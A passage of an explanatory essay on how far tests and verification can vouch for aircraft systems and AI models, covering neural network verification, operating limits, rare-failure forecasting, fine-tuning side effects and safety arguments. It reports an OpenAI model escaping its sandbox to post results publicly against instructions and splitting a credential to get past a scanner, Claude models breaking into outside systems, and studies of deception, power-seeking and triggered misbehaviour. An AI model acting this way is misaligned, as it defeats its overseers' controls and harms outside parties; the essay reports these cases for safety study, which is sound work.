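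They tested the program on a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had explored replacing an instruction table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 neural networks that needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and took five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. Earlier checks of such systems had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which leave gaps between the tested points.

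Katz and colleagues proved that none of the 42 networks to which the property applied would report "clear of conflict" in a defined region where the other aircraft was directly ahead. Another property required the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a limit when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, using more than four days of computing in total, and ran out of time on the other four.

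The program also found an input on which one network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already suggested this kind of error, and the developers planned to retrain the network. A violation can also mean that the property is wrong. One property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction, which may have been to turn.

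The size of the region can also affect how long a proof takes and whether the network's instruction stays the same. Around one input, the researchers proved in 6 seconds that the instruction stayed the same if each of the five inputs changed by up to 0.01. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took about four hours. Around another input, they proved the same for changes of up to 0.025 but found that a change within 0.05 could produce a different instruction.

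Whether aircraft stay apart depends on the sensors, the aircraft's movements and the other pilot as well as the network, so a proof about the network alone cannot guarantee it. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of which instructions avoid a collision. Their program used rounded arithmetic, so even its proofs about the network were not fully guaranteed.

### How far verification reaches

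Verification programs have become much faster. An annual competition still includes the ACAS Xu properties, and in 2026 it gave each program only 116 seconds for each one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 sets of problems in the main track, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 24. The winning program in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. Like the small example above, it calculates bounds and splits the region. Vibecheck, which its makers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second, solving 3,108.

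The participants voted on which problems to include, so these figures do not mean that verification works for 94% of networks in general. Both competition reports still call the verification of neural networks an open problem. Researchers had earlier run α,β-CROWN on six of the competition's image classifiers, which they had trained specifically to resist small changes to the inputs. They tested 10,000 problems per network and allowed 1,000 seconds for each. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of the 60,000 problems, and on 14% for one network.

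The largest network in the main track has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers were deliberately made small enough to verify. They have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while Llama-3.1-8B has about 100,000 times as many, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

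In one set of problems, which concerns chatbots, the programs verify a network of about 4,000 parameters that sorts sentences into two classes. A separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the proofs do not cover that model. To define a region, the designers generated reworded versions of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained their numbers. A person could still reword the sentence in a way that falls outside the box.

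Proofs for image models have a similar gap. They typically cover every small change to one photograph, such as a change of up to 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. A new photograph is almost never that close to an old one, so the proofs almost never cover it. With only five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, engineers can instead divide the full range of expected situations into parts and try to prove a property for each.

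Some researchers define regions that are closer to real distribution shifts. In one set of problems, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verification program checks whether the classifier reads all of them correctly. The proof covers the distortions that occur in practice only if the second network generates them.

Verification programs can have errors too. In 2026 the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required example of a violation, while α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. The organisers include problems with known answers to catch such errors. In the longer term, they want programs to produce proofs that others can check.

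### Writing the limits down

Once engineers have found a limit, they must put it in a form operators can use. The flight envelope does this for an aircraft. On many small aircraft, a red line on the airspeed dial marks the speed the pilot must never exceed. Some airliners enforce parts of the envelope automatically. On the Airbus A320, for example, the flight computers normally raise the nose if the aircraft goes too fast. If the computers lose reliable measurements of the air, they switch to simpler controls with fewer protections, and the pilots have to keep the aircraft within its limits.

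For automated road vehicles, the corresponding description is the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. It can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. As with the medical data on age and ethnicity, specifying each range separately is not enough if some combinations are untested. A car that works on dry roads at night and in rain by day may still fail on a wet road at night, when headlights reflect off the surface.

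When a car leaves its domain, the fallback depends on the car's level of automation. At Level 3 of the standard scale published by SAE International, an engineering association, a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system must reach a safe state without help, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the car to prompt the driver to take over before it leaves its permitted conditions. If the driver does not respond, the car must begin a manoeuvre to minimise the risk, usually by slowing to a stop. Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in that time, so it has to detect an approaching limit well before reaching it.

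### European guidance on machine learning in aviation

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

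In a 2026 summary of its approach, EASA asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". The evidence includes robustness tests, checks that the training data are representative, and performance monitoring. EASA's guidance distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of its machine-learning part.

Translating operating conditions into limits on a model's inputs is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on how to do it. Suppose a landing aid is meant to work in light rain. Its network receives pixels, not a measurement of rainfall, so the developers have to work out how rain changes the image. They may need separate limits for drops on the lens, low contrast and reflections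 from the runway, and enough test images for each combination.

A written limit is useful only if the system can detect when it has been crossed. If engineers have verified a network for a range of each of its inputs, checking whether a new case falls within those ranges takes only a few comparisons, and the result is exact. This check is simpler than the warning signals based on distance or uncertainty, but like them it cannot detect changes in variables that are not measured. A faulty sensor may also report a value within the range when the true value is outside it.

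The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the handover. The five-second delay in the ACAS X simulations made a correct instruction dangerous, so a person who takes over needs time to understand the situation and to act. A backup computer can respond faster, but it offers little protection if it relies on the same assumption as the main one, as Ariane 5's did.

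## From tests to deployment: language models and agents

Engineers can describe an aircraft's limits with a few measured variables, such as speed and altitude. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model trained on much of the written record, and researchers have reconstructed the algorithms behind only a handful of such a model's abilities, so they can seldom calculate where it will fail. Few subjects are entirely new to the model, but its uses can still differ from its tests in ways other than subject. These differences matter most for agents, which are models that repeatedly choose an action, such as running a computer command, and observe the result until they finish the task.

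- Tasks can be much longer. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one such action is 0.2%, but over 5,000 steps it is 39%.
- The model may have more power to act. A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until a person relies on it, whereas an agent with access to a company's servers can delete files by itself.
- There are far more uses than tests. Developers may test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to people who send billions.
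- Tests may contain cues that real use lacks, such as an invented company or an unusually convenient password. Models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, and a good result is then weak evidence about real use.

Cues can also make a real system look like a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Breaking into a computer, which may be the assigned task in a simulation, is a serious failure on a real system.

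### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures in a model that the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. While a limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring, it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed.

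In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It instead followed the contest's rules, which were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for code. The model was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access, but it spent an hour finding a vulnerability and then posted its results publicly.

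Earlier models had given up on the public submission when the sandbox stopped them, so the sandbox had seemed adequate partly because those models were not persistent. Similarly, the pilot's rule for lift worked because the air density hardly changed. More tests with the earlier models would not have revealed the sandbox's weakness.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been set. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never processed the whole credential. It wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a control that approved or blocked single actions could miss their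 combined effect.

OpenAI paused the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to retain them better. A new monitor checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. Users can also inspect long sessions more easily.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it took effect.

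OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to the earlier failures, so the replay is better evidence that they catch similar failures than that they would catch a new kind. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. A period without failures is more reassuring the more uses it included and the more closely those uses resemble later ones.

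### What a run of clean tests shows

If a model fails on a share p of its uses, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, this chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher failure rate. A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, the model would fail about 30,000 times in ten million uses.

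For larger numbers of tests, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot show this. To rule out more than one expected failure in ten million uses, a developer would need about 30 million clean tests, three times the number of uses.

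The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses. Suppose 1% of real uses are of a kind the tests leave out, and the model fails on all of them. Ten million uses would then include 100,000 failures, but the test results would not change. Testers must also notice every failure for the calculation to hold. If they notice only half, the highest failure rate consistent with 1,000 tests and no observed failures doubles to 0.6%.

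Anthropic's search for incidents shows how much a failure rate depends on which cases are counted. The company first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000 records. It later found a fourth in records the first search had missed. A wider search covered about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents and no others as severe, or about one in 120 million records.

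Neither figure is a good estimate of the risk in a new test with the same fault. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, with models that were online even though their instructions described a simulation. The useful rate is the share of runs under those conditions that led to a break-in. Adding hundreds of millions of other records lowers the overall rate without changing that share.

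### Extreme value theory

Nobody can run 30 million careful tests of every new model, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each test. One is extreme value theory, which hydrologists apply to unprecedented floods. It assumes that the tail of a distribution approaches one of a small family of curves, as is true of most familiar distributions. This convergence is similar to the one in the central limit theorem, where averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve even if the measurements themselves don't follow one.

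Let X be the quantity of interest, such as a river's flow, and u the threshold. As Engelke and colleagues set out, the chance that a value already above u is also above x is approximately

(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ sets the shape. If γ is negative, the values have a maximum. If γ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(x−u)/σ), which falls quickly. If γ is positive, the chance falls slowly, and values far beyond the record are less surprising.

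Suppose a river's flow is above 100 cubic metres per second on 1% of days, and σ is 20. According to the formula, the flow that the river exceeds on only one day in 10,000 is about 160 if γ = −0.2, 192 if γ = 0, and 251 if γ = 0.2. When γ is −0.2, the flow can never exceed 200. An engineer building a flood wall therefore has to estimate γ well, and the estimate uses only the days above the threshold. A higher threshold makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer days to fit it to.

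The theory supplies the shape of the curve, but it assumes that the largest recorded values and any larger ones belong to the same tail. A flood that bursts a dam upstream would violate this assumption. The dam's failure, like the shock wave on the P-38's wing, is a new process, and flows from ordinary years contain no sign of it.

### Forecasting rare answers

A single answer from a language model either shows an unwanted behaviour or does not, so if the behaviour never appears in a test, all the results are the same and there is no tail to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead uses the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that looks harmless in one attempt may produce the behaviour once in a thousand. Researchers can estimate this chance by repeating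 the query, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token.

Jones and colleagues examine how the largest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p) and assume that the tail of these scores has the γ = 0 shape. Under this assumption, −log p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold.

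Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 0.01. In base 10, −log p falls from 3 to 2, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. At the same rate, it should be 1.33 for 10,000 queries, a probability of about 5%, and 0.89 for 100,000 queries, or about 13%. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no failure, but could forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries in deployment will produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

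Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries per substance. They fitted the curve to the ten highest scores from a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared its forecasts with results from much larger samples. For speed, they mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a tail to the highest ones.

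| Forecast | Tail method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, which is large, but many of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were below 0.02. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The simpler method underestimated this probability in 72% of cases, and the tail method in 34%. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes a model seem safe to release.

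The chance of at least one harmful answer can be high even when no single query is especially risky. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Blocking a few of the queries would barely reduce it.

A smaller experiment came closer to real misuse. The researchers ran each of 10,000 queries on Claude 3.5 Haiku up to 500 times and checked the answers for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their forecasts for the worst query had an average error of only 0.17, a factor of about 1.5. When they forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time, they were right in 75% of cases.

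The researchers also forecast behaviour that no user had asked for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 descriptions of its role, such as a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the harder cases, where no description in the test sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. Answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what an agent does during a long task.

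All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study shifts in that distribution, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new applications as models improve. Their largest comparison covered a factor of 1,000 in the number of queries, and they suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. But in one of their experiments, on choosing between two models for finding harmful queries, the forecasts were somewhat too high, and the error grew as they forecast further ahead. This is a reason for caution about extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions, even if overestimating is the safer error.

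Forecasting complements a deliberate search for failures, such as the one for aircraft collisions. A search can find failures that are too rare to occur in use, or miss common ones because it covers the wrong inputs. A forecast avoids the first problem but gives no information about behaviour that appears only in response to a cue missing from every test query.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Developers also change their models after testing them. For example, they may fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, usually to teach it a skill or a style of answering. Fine-tuning can change the model's propensities, or how it tends to behave across many situations, including ones unrelated to the new examples.

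The best-known case is emergent misalignment, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned models on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing code with security vulnerabilities, and the models then behaved badly in many other areas. When the training examples contained insecure code only after a trigger, the wider misbehaviour appeared only when the trigger was present. Tests without the trigger could therefore miss the misbehaviour, however many queries they used.

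Emergent misalignment surprised researchers. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such side effects are predictable. They chose 24 traits, including cooperation, power-seeking, narcissism and caring about the user. For each trait, they fine-tuned three language models on 50 answers that displayed it, then measured how much each of the other 23 changed, using another language model to score the answers. They also tried other ways to bring out a trait, such as instructing the model to show it.

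The study compared several ways of forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning and scored each by rank correlation. Overall, the average side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation with the measured side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
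| The same model's average change when trained on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with its best instructions | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples chosen to show no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

Claude Opus 5.5 could read the trait definitions and the test questions but not the results. With the instructions that worked best, it predicted the direction of a change correctly 64% of the time, compared with 60% for the three models predicting their own changes. A capable model's reasoning about an experiment is therefore a much poorer guide than running the same experiment on a different model.

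The score of 0.71 is less impressive given that a forecast using only a model's average change, which ignores the trait the training was meant to teach, scored 0.58. Much of the change from fine-tuning seems not to depend on what the examples are about. In one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning apparently undid some of the training its developers had used to make it an assistant. The model tended to drift back towards its base model, the version from before that training, and the correlation between the drift and the difference between the two versions was 0.88.

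Some of the side effects would be hard to guess. Fine-tuning on cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations on the researchers' rescaled scores, although the related traits in people suggest the opposite. Fine-tuning a model to claim that it is sentient raised its tendency towards self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. The effects often did not work in reverse, so training a model on a harmful trait and looking for changes in harmless ones was a poor way to find these links (a correlation of 0.18).

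The three models learned each trait from the same 50 answers, so the agreement between them may come partly from the answers. For example, an answer written to show cooperation may also show obedience. The researchers trained each combination only once and do not know whether the results hold for larger models. They recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose.

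### Options too dangerous to test

Repeating the tests works only for behaviour that developers can safely provoke. In the sixth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers an AI system with a real opportunity to escape human control or cause a catastrophe. Its developers rely on it to reject that opportunity. Testing this directly would mean giving it the opportunity, and if it failed, they might not be able to correct the mistake. They therefore have to infer its behaviour in dangerous situations from its behaviour in safe ones and be right the first time, which Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

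The problem is not hopeless in itself. Carlsmith is confident that a close friend would not commit murder if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the Moon on the first attempt. The system also needs to behave well only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, not in every imaginable one.

Several things make it harder to infer from tests how advanced AI will behave in deployment. People may be unable to judge whether a system's complicated actions were good, even in a safe test, and may then reward bad behaviour during training. They cannot test how a model would behave in some situations, such as if it were much more intelligent. As models become more capable, fewer situations are safe to test, because a system that is good enough at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options almost anywhere. Researchers also understand little about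 how the models work inside.

Carlsmith considers deliberate deception the most difficult part. A system that wanted power might behave well in tests so that people would trust it with more. Developers cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take power, just as flight testers cannot safely fly far into flutter, but an aircraft does not adjust its damping to look safe. Developers can simulate the opportunity, but this gives useful evidence only if the model behaves as it would in the real situation.

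Carlsmith also thinks AI researchers have advantages that engineers and psychologists lack. They can run an AI system through an enormous number of safe situations, change one detail at a time and see how each kind of training alters the results. They can also study comparable changes in behaviour where failure would do no harm, for example when a model first gains a new power within a safe setting. If a system then behaves well when it first has a dangerous opportunity, this is meaningful evidence for the whole approach. But a more powerful system, or a new kind of opportunity, requires another inference that must also be right the first time.

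In its account of its long-running model, OpenAI argues for gradual deployment because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Developers should, in its view, begin with limited access, watch the model closely, keep the ability to pause or reverse the deployment, and turn each failure into a new test before widening access. This worked for the sandbox weakness, which OpenAI found while few people were using the model.

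The reply is strong when failures are noticeable and reversible, and when small ones come before large ones. Even the sandbox case did not fully meet these conditions, because nobody could undo the leak, though it did little harm. OpenAI quickly closed the public submission, but other contestants had already seen the model's method and used it in their own entries, several of which set records.

Gradual deployment only partly answers Carlsmith's argument, which concerns failures that would be both catastrophic and irreversible. Developers can widen access in small steps as long as they could recover from the worst likely failure at the next step. But at some point a step may give the system an opportunity to do harm that developers could not reverse. The disagreement is then about whether a model's good behaviour when it has small opportunities to do harm is evidence of how it will behave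 when it has large ones. It is good evidence if the same causes produce the behaviour in both cases, but poor evidence if the model behaves well only while it would gain little by misbehaving.

### Safety that depends on limited ability

A model that cannot carry out a harmful plan is safe from this danger whatever its propensities. Much of the current case for the safety of advanced models rests on evidence that they lack such abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. The second claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The listed limitations include the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow, and that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

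Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training for good behaviour. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

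A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had argued that the risk from that model and its successor, Opus 4.1, was very low, and that this conclusion applied to future models within a specified scope. Such a scope is a safety argument's range of validity. Anyone who argues from limited capabilities has to state how capable a model can become before the argument no longer applies.

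That limit may be close for some kinds of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the danger that AI systems greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Once a model can do serious harm, developers need direct evidence about how it will behave. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there is no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those tests.
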